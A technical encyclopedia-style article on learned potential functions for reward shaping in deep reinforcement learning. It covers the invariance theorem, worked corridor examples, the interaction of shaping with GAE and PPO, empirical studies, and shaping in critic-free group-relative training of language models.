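# Learned and model-generated potential functions in deep reinforcement learning

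## Shaping rewards, potential functions and the invariance theorem

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Reward shaping adds further reward to the task's own, usually to guide the agent before it has had any success. The added reward can change which behaviour earns the most, sometimes badly. Potential-based shaping avoids this problem. The designer chooses a potential function, which gives each state a number meant to reflect how promising it is, and at every step the agent receives the discounted change in that number as extra reward. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that rewards of this form do not change which behaviour is best.

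For a long time, people wrote most shaping rewards by hand. *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning* (Zou, Ren and colleagues, 2019) still described almost all shaping as hand-crafted, and gave the labour and expertise this takes as a reason to automate it. In deep reinforcement learning, where neural networks represent the agent's policy or its predictions, the potential can itself be a network trained on demonstrations, value estimates or distances to a goal. It can also be the output of a language model instructed to rate a state. The theorem sets no condition on how the potential is produced, so it covers a fixed learned potential as well as a hand-written one, but it doesn't guarantee that either will help the agent learn.

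### States, values and the corridor

A *state* is the situation the agent is in, and an *action* is something it can do there. After each action, the environment moves to a new state and returns a *reward* r, which is a single number. The *discount* γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. The *return* is the discounted sum of rewards from some moment on, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + ⋯. A *policy* π is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random.

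The *value* V(s) of a state s under a policy is the expected return from starting in s and following that policy. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in s and following the policy afterwards. The *advantage*, Q(s, a) − V(s), is how much better action a is than the policy's average behaviour in s. An optimal policy has the highest achievable value in every state, and V* and Q* denote its values.

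The example used from here on is a corridor with states 0, 1 and 2 in a row and a terminal goal just past state 2. The agent can step forward or back, and a step back from state 0 leaves it where it was. Entering the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and every other step gives a reward of 0. With γ = 0.9, the optimal values of states 0, 1 and 2 are 0.81, 0.9 and 1, because the states are three, two and one steps from the goal and the reward is discounted once for each step before the last.

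Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, uses a very similar grid to show the purpose of discounting. At γ = 1, a longer route to the goal is worth as much as the direct one, so the optimal values don't indicate which way to step. At γ = 0.9, the direct route is worth more. In state 1, for example, stepping forward is worth 0.9 and stepping back is worth 0.729.

The agent has to estimate all this from experience. A *critic* is a neural network trained to predict the return from a state, or from a state and action. It can learn before an episode ends by *bootstrapping*, which means using its own prediction for a later state in place of the rewards that would follow. The *TD error* (temporal-difference error) is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, minus the value of the current state, r + γV(s') − V(s). It measures how far the current predictions are from what one step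 of experience suggests. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly, making actions more likely when good returns followed them. Those returns are noisy, so they usually subtract a *baseline*, a quantity that does not depend on the action, to reduce the variance.

### Sparse rewards and farmed bonuses

The corridor has a sparse reward, meaning that almost every step gives a reward of zero. Until the agent first reaches the goal, it sees only zero rewards, so a learner whose value estimates start at zero has nothing to correct. An agent that steps forward or back at random takes n(n + 1) steps on average to leave a corridor of n states from state 0, which is 12 steps for this corridor and 10,100 for one with 100 states. In these corridors, a wrong step only delays the agent. If a task instead requires ten correct choices in a row, each between two options, and any mistake ends the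 attempt, random behaviour succeeds about once in a thousand tries.

When the agent first reaches the goal, one-step bootstrapping from zero values changes only the value of state 2. The value of state 1 changes on a later pass, when the agent moves from it to state 2, which now has a positive value. The value of state 0 changes on a pass after that.

Rewarding an agent for intermediate progress can teach it to repeat the rewarded behavior instead of completing the task. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. They added a reward to encourage progress toward the goal, but the agent learned to ride in a loop, collecting the bonus again and again. Murphy gives a football example in which an agent rewarded for touching the ball learns to touch it, let go and touch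 it again.

In the corridor, even a small bonus can change the best policy. Suppose the designer adds a bonus of 0.3 for every forward step and no penalty for stepping back. From state 2, entering the goal now gives a return of 1.3 and ends the episode, while stepping back to state 1 and forward again forever gives about 1.42. The best policy under the modified reward therefore walks up to the goal and then alternates between states 1 and 2 without entering it. The best policy enters the goal only if the bonus is below about 0.27. Finding that threshold requires solving the task first, which the designer of a real environment cannot do.

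### The theorem and its proof

Potential-based shaping replaces the free-standing bonus with a difference. Let Φ be any function that gives each state a finite number. For a move from s to s', the agent receives the ordinary reward plus the shaping term

F(s, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

A step to a more promising state earns something, and a step back has to repay it. To see what this does to the return, take a path s₀, s₁, s₂ and onward, and add up the shaping terms with the discount that the return applies to them:

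(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does γ²Φ(s₂), and so on down the line. This cancellation is *telescoping*. After T steps only the two ends remain:

F₀ + γF₁ + … + γ^(T−1)F_(T−1) = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

The final term vanishes when the episode ends in a terminal state with potential zero, and it shrinks to nothing when the episode runs forever with γ below 1 and a bounded potential. With a tilde for quantities that come from the shaped reward, and G for the return, this leaves

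G̃ = G − Φ(s₀).

The agent's choices have no influence on Φ(s₀), because the agent is already in s₀ when it makes the first of them. And since the identity holds along every path, it also holds on average over paths, however random the environment is. So for any policy at all,

Q̃(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

Ṽ(s) = V(s) − Φ(s).

In each state, shaping lowers the value of every action by the same amount, so the best action remains the best. The action gap, which is the difference in value between the best action and the runner-up, also stays the same. Advantages are unchanged too, because shaping lowers the state's value by the same amount as the action values. This property, called policy invariance, applies to bad policies as well as optimal ones, so shaping does not change how any two policies compare from a given starting state.

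*Reward shaping*, a web tutorial, correctly gives the shaped return as the plain return minus the potential of the first state, but it gives the shaped action value as Q + Φ, whereas the derivation gives Q − Φ. Adding Φ is correct when recovering unshaped action values from shaped ones.

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, explains the guarantee by noting that no cycle yields a net benefit from shaping. This is exactly true for γ = 1, because the shaping terms around a loop sum to zero. With a discount, a loop of k steps that starts and ends in s contributes (γ^k − 1)Φ(s), which is a loss if Φ(s) is positive and a gain if Φ(s) is negative. The gain does not make looping worthwhile, because repeating the loop forever gives a discounted total of −Φ(s), the same shaping total the agent would get by going from s to the goal or along any other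 path.

The theorem also has a converse, which is easy to overinterpret. In their abstract, Ng and colleagues describe the potential form as *necessary* in the sense that any other transformation may lead to suboptimal policies unless one assumes something further about the environment. (Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant is also safe, but they set it aside as familiar.) The potential form is necessary if a designer wants a guarantee in advance that holds for any transitions and any task rewards. For every shaping term that is not a potential difference, there is some environment in which optimizing the shaped reward gives a suboptimal policy for the original task.

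A shaping reward that is not potential-based is not guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy, but many such rewards may be harmless in a particular environment. For example, no potential could generate the bonus of 0.2 for stepping forward in the corridor, yet the best policy still goes straight to the goal. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises all the reward transformations that preserve the optimal policies of a given task, and potential shaping accounts for only some of them. Using the others requires knowledge of the task that designers usually lack.

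### Two potentials in the corridor

Suppose the designer knows the optimal values and uses them as the potential, so Φ is 0.81, 0.9 and 1 for the three states and 0 for the goal. Stepping from 0 to 1 then earns 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0, and entering the goal earns 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 1 = 0. Every forward step earns 0, and every other step earns a negative reward. For example, going back from 1 to 0 earns 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.9 = −0.171.

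A learned potential will not be this good. Suppose an imperfect one assigns 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 to the three states, and the goal is again at 0. It ranks the three states correctly but gives them the wrong values.

| Step | Task reward | Shaped reward, Φ = V* | Shaped reward, imperfect Φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 1 to 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 2 to goal | 1 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0, stepping back | 0 | −0.081 | −0.05 |
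| 1 back to 0 | 0 | −0.171 | −0.15 |
| 2 back to 1 | 0 | −0.19 | −0.36 |

Walking straight to the goal under the imperfect potential gives a return of 0.04 + 0.9 × 0.21 + 0.81 × 0.1 = 0.31. This equals the unshaped return minus the potential of the starting state, 0.81 − 0.5, even though the individual rewards look arbitrary, with the step from state 1 to state 2 earning about five times the reward of the step from 0 to 1. In state 1, the shaped optimal values are 0.3 for going forward and 0.129 for going back. The gap between them is 0.171, the same as without shaping.

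The middle column illustrates a general result proved by Zou and colleagues. With Φ = V*, the expected shaped reward of an action equals Q*(s, a) minus the largest Q* in that state, so optimal actions earn zero on average and all others earn less. Zou and colleagues call this optimal for credit assignment, the problem of working out which actions led to a later success. An agent that maximized only its expected next shaped reward would still act optimally over the long term.

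When the potential is V*, the shaped reward for an optimal action is zero on average, but not at every step. Suppose a state's only action leads with equal probability to a state worth 1 or a state worth 0, with no immediate reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, the original state is worth 0.45, so the shaped reward is +0.45 after one outcome and −0.45 after the other, even though the agent made no mistake in either case. Zou and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on batches of data to average out the noise. Circularity is a larger problem, since anyone who already had V* and knew where each action leads could pick the best action by looking one step ahead. The result is therefore best treated as a target for training a potential, and it offers little guidance about potentials that only partly match V*.

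The proof also requires the γ in F to be the same γ used in the return. Programmers sometimes omit it and use Φ(s') − Φ(s) as the shaping reward. The terms then fail to cancel, leaving −Φ(s₀) plus a reward proportional to (1 − γ)Φ(s) for each later state the agent visits. This encourages the agent to stay in high-potential states. For example, suppose the imperfect potential is doubled to 1, 1.2 and 1.8. Without the γ, entering the goal from state 2 is worth 1 − 1.8 = −0.8, while pacing between 2 and 1 forever is worth about −0.32, so the agent never enters the goal. With the γ restored, pacing is worth −1.8 and entering the goal is still worth −0.8, so the agent enters.

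### In a table, a potential is a starting point

The theorem concerns where learning should end up. For the simplest learners there is an equally exact account of what happens on the way. Q-learning in its original form keeps a table with one entry for every state and action, and after each step it moves the entry for the action just taken by a fraction α of the error

r + γ max Q(s', a') − Q(s, a),

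where the maximum runs over the actions a' available in the next state. Wiewiora compares two such learners. One starts from a table Q₀ and receives shaping rewards from a fixed potential. The other receives no shaping at all but starts from Q₀ + Φ, with the potential of each state added to all of that state's entries. Given the same experiences, the two make identical changes to their tables at every step.

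The proof is by induction. Before any learning, neither table has changed, so the changes agree. Suppose they still agree after some number of steps. On the next transition, the shaped learner's error contains γΦ(s') − Φ(s) because its reward does. The other learner's error contains Φ(s') inside the maximum and Φ(s) in the entry it subtracts. Because Φ(s') is the same for every action a', it comes out of the maximum as γΦ(s'), and the two errors are equal. Both tables therefore change by the same amount and still differ by exactly Φ(s) in each state.

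That constant difference does not affect most rules for choosing actions. Picking the highest entry, picking it most of the time and a random action otherwise, and choosing with softmax probabilities all depend only on differences between entries in the same state, so the two learners behave indistinguishably under any of these rules. Wiewiora extends the result to Sarsa, a relative of Q-learning that learns about the policy it is following, and to other TD methods. For environments with discrete states, he advises skipping the shaping and using the potential to initialize the table.

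In the corridor, for example, take Φ = V* and α = 0.5, and let the agent's first move be a step back from state 1 to state 0. The shaped learner's entry goes from 0 to −0.0855, and the other learner's goes from 0.9 to 0.8145. Both entries drop by 0.0855, and both learners now prefer to go forward in state 1, although neither has reached the goal. The imperfect potential also helps at this stage. In state 0, a first step forward raises its entry by 0.02 and a first step back lowers its entry by 0.025, whereas an unshaped learner that started from zeros would still value both moves equally.

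A potential can just as easily favor the wrong action. If we swap two of the scores, so that states 0, 1 and 2 have potentials 0.6, 0.5 and 0.9, a forward step from state 0 earns −0.15 and bumping against the end of the corridor earns −0.06. After one try of each, the learner prefers the wall. It will correct this preference, since the optimal policy has not changed, but it needs extra experience to do so. Wiewiora warned that the choice of potential can hurt learning in this way. In tasks where the agent must reach a goal, he points out, starting values below the true ones can make the search time before the first success exponential in the number of states and actions. Optimistic starting values keep it polynomial in deterministic environments. The 1999 theorem compares policies and does not cover the time an agent takes to find them.

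For a table learner, a fixed potential only sets the starting values, which experience gradually overwrites. Most deep reinforcement learning uses a network instead of a table. The network shares its parameters across states, so it has no separate entries to set to Φ, and the equivalence between shaping and initialization no longer holds as it stands. Wiewiora thought shaping might still help agents with continuous states or a restricted representation of them, but left the analysis to others. Many deep methods also don't choose actions by comparing action values. The invariance theorem still applies to the task, so it seems unclear what a learned potential can change for these learners, since only −Φ(s₀) survives in the return and no action can alter it.

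## How baselines and advantage estimation change the effect of shaping

Many deep reinforcement learning agents learn a policy directly and use a critic to score its actions. Giving such an agent shaping rewards is equivalent to adding the potential to its critic's output. So apart from its effect on noise, the potential affects learning only to the extent that the agent relies on its critic, and only while the critic is inaccurate.

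### The policy gradient and its critic

A policy-gradient method represents the policy π as a neural network. It runs the policy for a while and then changes the network's parameters in the direction

Σ Ψ_t ∇ log π(a_t | s_t),

with one term for each step t. Here ∇ log π(a_t | s_t) is the change in parameters that makes the agent's action at step t more likely, and Ψ_t is a score for that action. A positive score makes the action more likely in future and a negative score makes it less likely.

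The simplest score for an action is the return G_t that followed it. In the corridor, every walk that reaches the goal has a positive return, so this score makes even a step into the wall more likely if the agent then reaches the goal. Subtracting a baseline b(s_t) helps, and it doesn't change the average update. The action probabilities in a state always sum to 1, so ∇ log π averages to zero over the actions the policy would choose. Because b(s_t) is the same for every action, multiplying ∇ log π by it still gives an average of zero.

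With a baseline close to the state's value, the score becomes an estimate of the advantage. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, note that the true advantage would give almost the lowest possible variance. They estimate it from the critic's TD errors, δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t), by adding them up with a second discount λ between 0 and 1:

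Â_t = δ_t + γλδ_{t+1} + (γλ)²δ_{t+2} + …

This is generalized advantage estimation, or GAE. At λ = 0, only the first TD error counts, so the critic's prediction for the next state replaces all later rewards. At λ = 1, the predictions for later states cancel, leaving G_t − V(s_t), where the critic is only a baseline. Lower values of λ reduce the noise from later events but bias the scores if the critic is wrong. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, usually computes its scores with GAE and limits how far one round of updates can move the policy.

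### The potential becomes part of the critic

Now give the agent shaped rewards, and let Ṽ be the critic it trains on them. Its TD error is

δ̃_t = r_t + γΦ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t) + γṼ(s_{t+1}) − Ṽ(s_t)

= r_t + γ[Ṽ(s_{t+1}) + Φ(s_{t+1})] − [Ṽ(s_t) + Φ(s_t)].

The second line is the TD error on the plain reward for a critic whose output is Ṽ + Φ. Since GAE sums TD errors, the advantages also match for every sample and every λ.

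The same substitution works for the critic's training. In an episode that ends with zero potential, the critic learns to predict the shaped return, G_t − Φ(s_t). Its prediction error is therefore Ṽ(s_t) + Φ(s_t) − G_t, which is also the error of Ṽ + Φ as a prediction of the plain return. An agent that receives shaping rewards therefore makes the same updates throughout training as one that receives none but adds Φ to its critic's output, if both start from the same weights and draw the same random numbers.

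*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) states the identity for TD errors and GAE. An appendix to *PROMPTMINER* (2025), a paper on recovering the prompts behind generated images, extends it to PPO's policy objective and critic loss. According to Khabibullaev and Dandekar, the identity holds only if the potential is zero at terminal states, the agent bootstraps correctly when a time limit cuts an episode short, and nothing rescales the rewards.

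The identity resembles Wiewiora's equivalence for tabular learning, except that Φ stays in the sum Ṽ + Φ permanently instead of serving as a starting value that learning overwrites. The network therefore has to learn V − Φ. This remainder may be small and easy to learn if Φ resembles V, but if Φ jumps where V is smooth, the network has to learn the same jumps with the opposite sign.

The effect of shaping also depends on the critic's initial output. A new network typically predicts values near zero, so Φ makes up nearly all of the effective critic at the start. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) find similarly that how well agents that learn action values can exploit shaping rewards depends on their initial values and on the task's own rewards.

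### λ decides whether the potential steers the agent

At λ = 1, in an episode that ends with zero potential, the shaped agent's advantage is

Â_t = G_t − [Ṽ(s_t) + Φ(s_t)].

The potential appears only at the current state, where the action cannot affect it. It is therefore part of the baseline and, on average, does not push the policy toward high-potential states, however large the individual shaping rewards are. It does change the variance, reducing it if Ṽ + Φ is a better baseline than the agent would otherwise have and raising it if not.

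Below λ = 1 the cancellation is incomplete. *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) gives the general rule for a bonus: with the critic held fixed, a bonus enters the advantage of every earlier step in the rollout, with weight γλ raised to the number of steps between them. Applying this rule to shaping takes one more step. A state k steps ahead contributes γΦ when the agent arrives there, with weight (γλ)^(k−1), and −Φ when the agent leaves, with weight (γλ)^k. At λ = 1 the two are equal and opposite. Otherwise a fraction 1 − λ of the arrival bonus survives, and the potential's total contribution to Â_t is

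−Φ(s_t) + γ(1 − λ)[Φ(s_{t+1}) + γλΦ(s_{t+2}) + (γλ)²Φ(s_{t+3}) + …].

The first term is still a baseline, but the bracketed term depends on where the action leads, so it favours actions that lead to high potentials.

In the corridor, the agent uses the imperfect potential of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, and its untrained critic outputs zero everywhere. The table shows the size of the effect by giving the advantage of the first action in two walks from state 0. One walk goes straight to the goal, and the other steps into the wall first and then goes straight.

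| λ | Plain: forward | Plain: wall | Plain: gap | Shaped: forward | Shaped: wall | Shaped: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | −0.05 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.2025 | 0.091 | 0.111 | 0.155 | 0.020 | 0.135 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.729 | 0.081 | 0.31 | 0.229 | 0.081 |

For λ = 0.5, the shaped advantage of going forward is 0.04 + 0.45 × 0.21 + 0.45² × 0.1, or 0.155, and the plain advantage is 0.45² × 1, or 0.2025. Shaping lowers the advantage of going forward but widens the gap between the two actions, which determines which action gains probability. At λ = 1, shaping lowers both advantages by 0.5 and the gap stays at 0.081, the true difference in value between the two walks. At λ = 0.5, the plain gap is already wider than the true difference, and shaping widens it further. At λ = 0, the plain advantages of the two actions are equal, while the shaped gap is close to the true difference.

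This push is part of the bias that any inaccurate critic causes. Let e(s) be the amount by which Ṽ + Φ overestimates the policy's true value in s. GAE is unbiased at every λ when the critic is correct, so all of its bias comes from e, which enters as γ(1 − λ)[e(s_{t+1}) + γλe(s_{t+2}) + …]. An untrained critic causes this bias even without shaping, when e is −V, and shaping changes e to Φ − V. That should help if Φ is a fair estimate of V, but a poor potential can do harm. Swapping the potentials of states 0 and 1 changes the gap to −0.09 at λ = 0, so the agent prefers the wall, and to 0.065 at λ = 0.5, but leaves it at 0.081 at λ = 1.

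The potential's influence fades as the critic learns V − Φ. For a policy that always walks straight to the goal, the fully trained Ṽ is 0.31, 0.3 and 0.1. The TD error in state 0 is then 0.04 + 0.9 × 0.3 − 0.31 = 0 for going forward and −0.05 + 0.9 × 0.31 − 0.31 = −0.081 for moving into the wall. The gap equals the true one at every λ, so the potential has no further influence. A critic that can't represent Φ never reaches this point. Khabibullaev and Dandekar's agent, for instance, sees only a small area around itself, while the designer computes the potential from the whole map. They point out that a narrower view lets Φ supply more missing information but also makes V − Φ harder to learn.

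The strength of the push depends on both discounts, γ and λ. At the common setting of γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, the weights on later potentials add up to about 0.83, spread over roughly the next 17 steps. An untrained critic therefore still leaves a substantial preference for actions that soon lead to high potentials. The push remains even at λ = 1 if a rollout stops in the middle of an episode, as PPO's rollouts usually do. The agent then replaces the missing rewards with the critic's prediction for the last state, which includes Φ at that state. For the first step of a rollout of T steps, this Φ has weight γ^T, which at γ = 0.99 is 0.79 for 24 steps and 0.28 for 128. This is one way a potential can guide an agent before its first success, when all the unshaped rewards are zero.

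### Advantage estimation as shaping

Schulman and colleagues connected shaping to GAE by using the critic as the potential. The shaped reward is then the TD error, r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t). Summing these rewards with the original discount γ gives the plain return minus a baseline, so shaping adds nothing beyond the baseline. GAE results from using the steeper discount γλ instead.

They explain the steeper discount with a response function, which measures how much knowing the agent's current action changes the expected reward l steps later. In a task with delayed rewards, the response can be large at long delays, so a steep discount on plain rewards would discard real effects of the action. Shaping with the policy's true value function moves the entire response to delay zero, because the value of the next state already reflects what the action will lead to. Later shaped rewards then average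 zero whatever the action was, so cutting them off removes only noise. An approximate critic shortens the response but leaves some of it at later delays, so the steeper discount removes some signal along with the noise.

At γ = 0.99, rewards up to about 100 steps away matter. Adding λ = 0.95 reduces this to about 17 steps for shaped rewards. In Schulman and colleagues' experiments, intermediate values of λ worked best, from 0.92 to 0.99 for balancing a pole on a cart (averaged over 21 runs) and from 0.96 to 0.99 for teaching a simulated biped to walk (over nine runs). They found the bias at λ = 0 prohibitively large.

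An agent that uses GAE is therefore already shaping its rewards with its own critic, and a designer who adds Φ changes the total potential from Ṽ to Ṽ + Φ. If the critic is good, Φ can add little. Φ can help most early in training, or in states where the critic has too little data to be accurate.

### Standardised advantages and rescaled rewards

PPO implementations often standardise advantages before the policy update by subtracting the batch mean and dividing by the batch standard deviation. This makes the update insensitive to a common scale factor, but a potential adds a different amount to the advantages in each state, and the extra spread between states increases the standard deviation.

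Suppose the two corridor walks above form one batch of seven steps, with λ = 1 and an untrained critic. The standard deviation of the advantages is 0.094 without shaping and 0.090 with the imperfect potential, so the gap of 0.081 between going forward and hitting the wall equals 0.86 or 0.90 standard deviations, respectively. Multiplying the potential by c = 10 raises the standard deviation to 1.59, and the same gap is then 0.05 standard deviations. The difference the agent needs to learn from is about one-seventeenth as large in the update, as if its learning rate had been cut.

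In the same batch, entering the goal from state 2 has an advantage of 1 − 9 = −8, which standardises to about −1.5. The agent only went forward from state 2 in this batch, so the update makes the best action in the corridor less likely. Averaged over many tries of every action in state 2, this effect would cancel, because stepping back would have an even lower advantage. A trained critic would remove both problems by learning the offset that the potential adds to each state's return.

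Adding a constant to Φ can make the policy gradient noisier, because it leaves an untrained critic's values off by a constant. Höftmann, Robine and Harmeling (2026) analyze the same kind of error in *Relative Value Learning*, where the critic predicts only differences in value between states, so its values are off by an unknown constant C in each rollout. This shifts every advantage by (1 − γ)C times the sum of the powers of γλ over the rest of the rollout. They argue that the shift leaves the expected gradient unchanged but can raise the gradient's variance. The argument requires that the length of the rest of the rollout not depend on the action, which fails when an action can end the episode.

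Implementations often also rescale rewards, dividing them by a running estimate of the spread of returns. Shaping rewards count toward that spread, so a large potential shrinks the task reward the learner receives. The divisor also changes during training, so the bonus for arriving in a state and the penalty for leaving it can be divided by slightly different amounts, and the telescoping is no longer exact. Khabibullaev and Dandekar rescaled rewards this way and describe the critic identity as only approximate in their experiments.

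Wong and Campajola (2026), in *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough*, show that standardising advantages does not protect an agent from badly scaled rewards. They trained PPO to trade as a broker in a simulated market that has an exact solution. Multiplying every reward by 100 lowered the payoff in all five runs, by 29.24 on average (95% interval 24.54 to 33.93), even though standardising the advantages should cancel the factor. The critic explained only 42% of the variance in returns, down from 93%. Having to predict values 100 times larger may also affect the policy through the critic. Their setup limits the size of the gradient, and if the actor and critic share that limit, a very large critic error leaves only a small gradient for the policy. A potential that is too large could cause the same problem until the critic learns to offset it.

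### Little gain in speed, more tolerance to scaling

*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (Jeon, Heim and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known comparison on a complex robot. It used PPO, with γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, to train a simulated MIT Humanoid to run at commanded speeds and turning rates. The policy controlled ten leg joints. The baseline reward favoured matching the commands and penalised falls, high torques and abrupt changes in action. The paper also considered three quantities that measured whether the torso was upright, whether the body was near a height of 0.6 metres and whether the leg joints were near a regular posture.

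One group of agents received only the baseline reward. A second also received the three quantities directly at every step. A third used the same quantities as potentials, so its agents were rewarded for changes in them rather than for their values. Each group had ten training runs, each with 4,096 simulated robots and 1,000 rounds of updates. Jeon and colleagues compared the groups on the baseline reward alone, so that the shaping rewards could not inflate the results.

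All three groups ended with similar performance. Potential-based shaping reached a slightly higher return slightly sooner, a gain Jeon and colleagues call marginal. This is unsurprising given the critic identity, because with nearly 100,000 transitions in each round, the critic can probably learn quickly enough that a better starting point helps little.

The runs with potentials also varied less, with a variance of 0.946 against 1.905 for direct shaping and 2.025 for the baseline alone. The other two variances are only about twice as large. If these are variances of roughly normal final scores, a standard two-sided test with ten runs per group would need a ratio of about four to reach the 5% level, so the difference may be due to chance.

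Direct and potential-based shaping differed more when the weight of each shaping quantity was varied separately, from a tenth to ten times its tuned value. At high weights, agents rewarded directly for these quantities sacrificed performance on the baseline task. Rewarding an upright torso was especially harmful, because running involves leaning and swaying. The potential-based versions performed far more consistently. At the tuned weights, direct shaping held the body at a height of 0.596 metres, almost exactly the target, while the agents with potentials ran at 0.639.

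Some of this tolerance follows from the form of the reward. The tuned weight for the direct torso reward was 5, so at ten times that weight it gives up to 50 at every step, compared with at most 10 for perfect tracking of the commanded speed. The tuned weight for the torso potential was 1. At ten times that weight, its shaping rewards total no more than 10 over an entire episode, because they telescope. The two sweeps also cover different absolute ranges because their tuned weights differ, which somewhat favours the potentials.

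Jeon and colleagues did not use the exact shaping term. They set γ to 1 in F but kept PPO's own discount at 0.99, because they found that discounting the potential could make learning unstable. As in the corridor, leaving out γ adds a direct bonus for being in high-potential states, here 0.01Φ(s') at every step. With the upright-torso potential at ten times its tuned weight, holding a perfect posture forever would add 10 to the discounted return, against 1,000 for perfect speed tracking, so the departure from invariance is small. Even so, it makes one of their results harder to interpret. Agents trained with only the baseline reward tended to run with their legs turned inward, and both kinds of shaping corrected this. The potentials may have helped by steering early learning away from a poor gait, or the small direct bonus may have been enough.

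### Tests with PPO since 2025

Recent experiments found less consistent effects on learning speed. Khabibullaev and Dandekar used the exact shaping term, with zero potential at terminal states, and preregistered their comparisons. Their agents had to cross a small grid through a single opening in a line of lava or in a wall. They tested two potentials, the straight-line distance to the goal and the length of the shortest open path. They trained the agents using PPO with λ = 0.95 and ran each condition ten times.

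On the lava task with the wider view, the area under the success curve (1 for an agent that always succeeds) was 0.56 without shaping and 0.84 with the shortest-path potential. The corrected p-value of 0.0499 is borderline, but with the narrower view the gain was larger, from 0.44 to 0.79, and the evidence was stronger (p = 0.007). The straight-line potential produced no detectable gain with either view. The unshaped agent mostly struggled to find the opening, and the shortest-path potential guides the agent through it. By the critic identity, this potential only changes the critic's initial predictions, yet the gain in learning speed was large.

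The push toward high potentials appeared early in training. Under the straight-line potential, stepping into lava earns an immediate bonus, because all non-terminal potentials are negative and the terminal potential is zero. In the first 500,000 steps, 53% of training episodes with the wider view ended in lava, compared with 23% without shaping. The discounted shaping total over a whole episode is the same for death as for success, so an agent that scored its actions by complete returns would have had no such incentive on average.

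The unshaped agent with the narrower view reached 0.94 when the wall replaced the lava. The straight-line potential lowered this to 0.82 (p = 0.002). With the shortest-path potential, three of ten runs never learned the task, although the average difference from the unshaped agents was not significant. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suggest that the critic may have been unable to learn V − Φ from a narrow view, or that reward rescaling was responsible, but they tested neither explanation. They also tested whether shaping helped more under the narrower view and found no clear evidence that it did.

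Wong and Campajola used their market's known optimal value function for unlimited trading speed as Φ, with γ = 1 and λ = 0.99. This ought to be an ideal potential. They paired each of five shaped agents with an unshaped agent that had the same initial weights and market paths. Shaping raised the mean payoff by 1.57, but the 95% interval ran from −5.00 to 8.14, and the shaped agent did better in only three of the five pairs. Shaping also raised the standard deviation of the per-step reward by about 75%.

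Zou and colleagues showed that when the potential is the optimal value function, the next shaped reward alone ranks actions correctly on average. But these agents used λ = 0.99, so each advantage also included the noisy shaped rewards of roughly a hundred later steps. This is a plausible reason why such a good potential made so little difference. The potential also describes the optimal policy, while the critic has to evaluate the current one, which performed much worse in these experiments. The critic therefore still had to learn the large difference between the two policies' values.

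In legged locomotion, *MAPL* (2026) reports larger effects than Jeon and colleagues did. Its agents learn from a reward model trained on preferences, and adding the change in a potential to their reward improved learning speed and final performance on all four tasks. But adding a potential difference to the rewards from two competing methods often made training unstable or caused it to level off early. *MAPL* attributes this to poorly structured rewards in those methods but does not test this explanation separately.

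Neither Wong and Campajola nor Khabibullaev and Dandekar varied the scale of the potential, so the evidence for Jeon and colleagues' finding that potentials tolerate a wide range of weights still comes mainly from one simulated robot with a slightly inexact shaping term. The corridor calculation suggests that the finding should fail early in training, when a large potential dominates the standardised advantages and the critic has not yet learned to cancel it.

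## Shaping in group-relative training, where there is no critic

A potential affects how a PPO agent learns mainly by changing its critic's output. Many language models now do reinforcement learning without a critic, using the average score of several attempts at the same task as the baseline. In the simplest form of this training, exact potential-based shaping does not change any update. If each step gets its own return, the potential does affect the updates, because it acts as a baseline that varies from step to step.

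### One advantage for the whole attempt

For a language model, the state is the context x_t, which contains the task and everything the model has written so far. For an agent that uses tools, it also contains what the tools returned. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) treats each token as an action. Other work treats each reasoning step as an action, and the argument here applies to both.

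Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several attempts at one task and scores each by its outcome, typically 1 for success and 0 for failure. The advantage of attempt i is

Â_i = (R_i − mean(R)) / std(R),

where R_i is its score and the mean and standard deviation run over the group. Every token of the attempt gets this same advantage. The update is otherwise close to PPO's, and some versions leave out the division by the standard deviation, as *From Absolute to Relative* (2026) notes. Dropping the critic saves computation. When Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, compared ways of estimating advantages for a mathematics model, the version with a critic took about 30% longer for its forward and backward passes.

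If a shaping term has γ = 1 and a potential of zero at the end of each attempt, the shaping rewards telescope, and the attempt's total is its outcome minus Φ(x₀). All attempts in the group start from the same x₀, so shaping subtracts the same amount from every total and from the group mean, and the standard deviation doesn't change.

Suppose four attempts score 1, 0, 0 and 1, and Φ(x₀) = 0.2. Without shaping, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, and the advantages are 1, −1, −1 and 1. With shaping, the totals are 0.8, −0.2, −0.2 and 0.8. Their mean is 0.3 and their standard deviation is still 0.5, so the advantages are the same.

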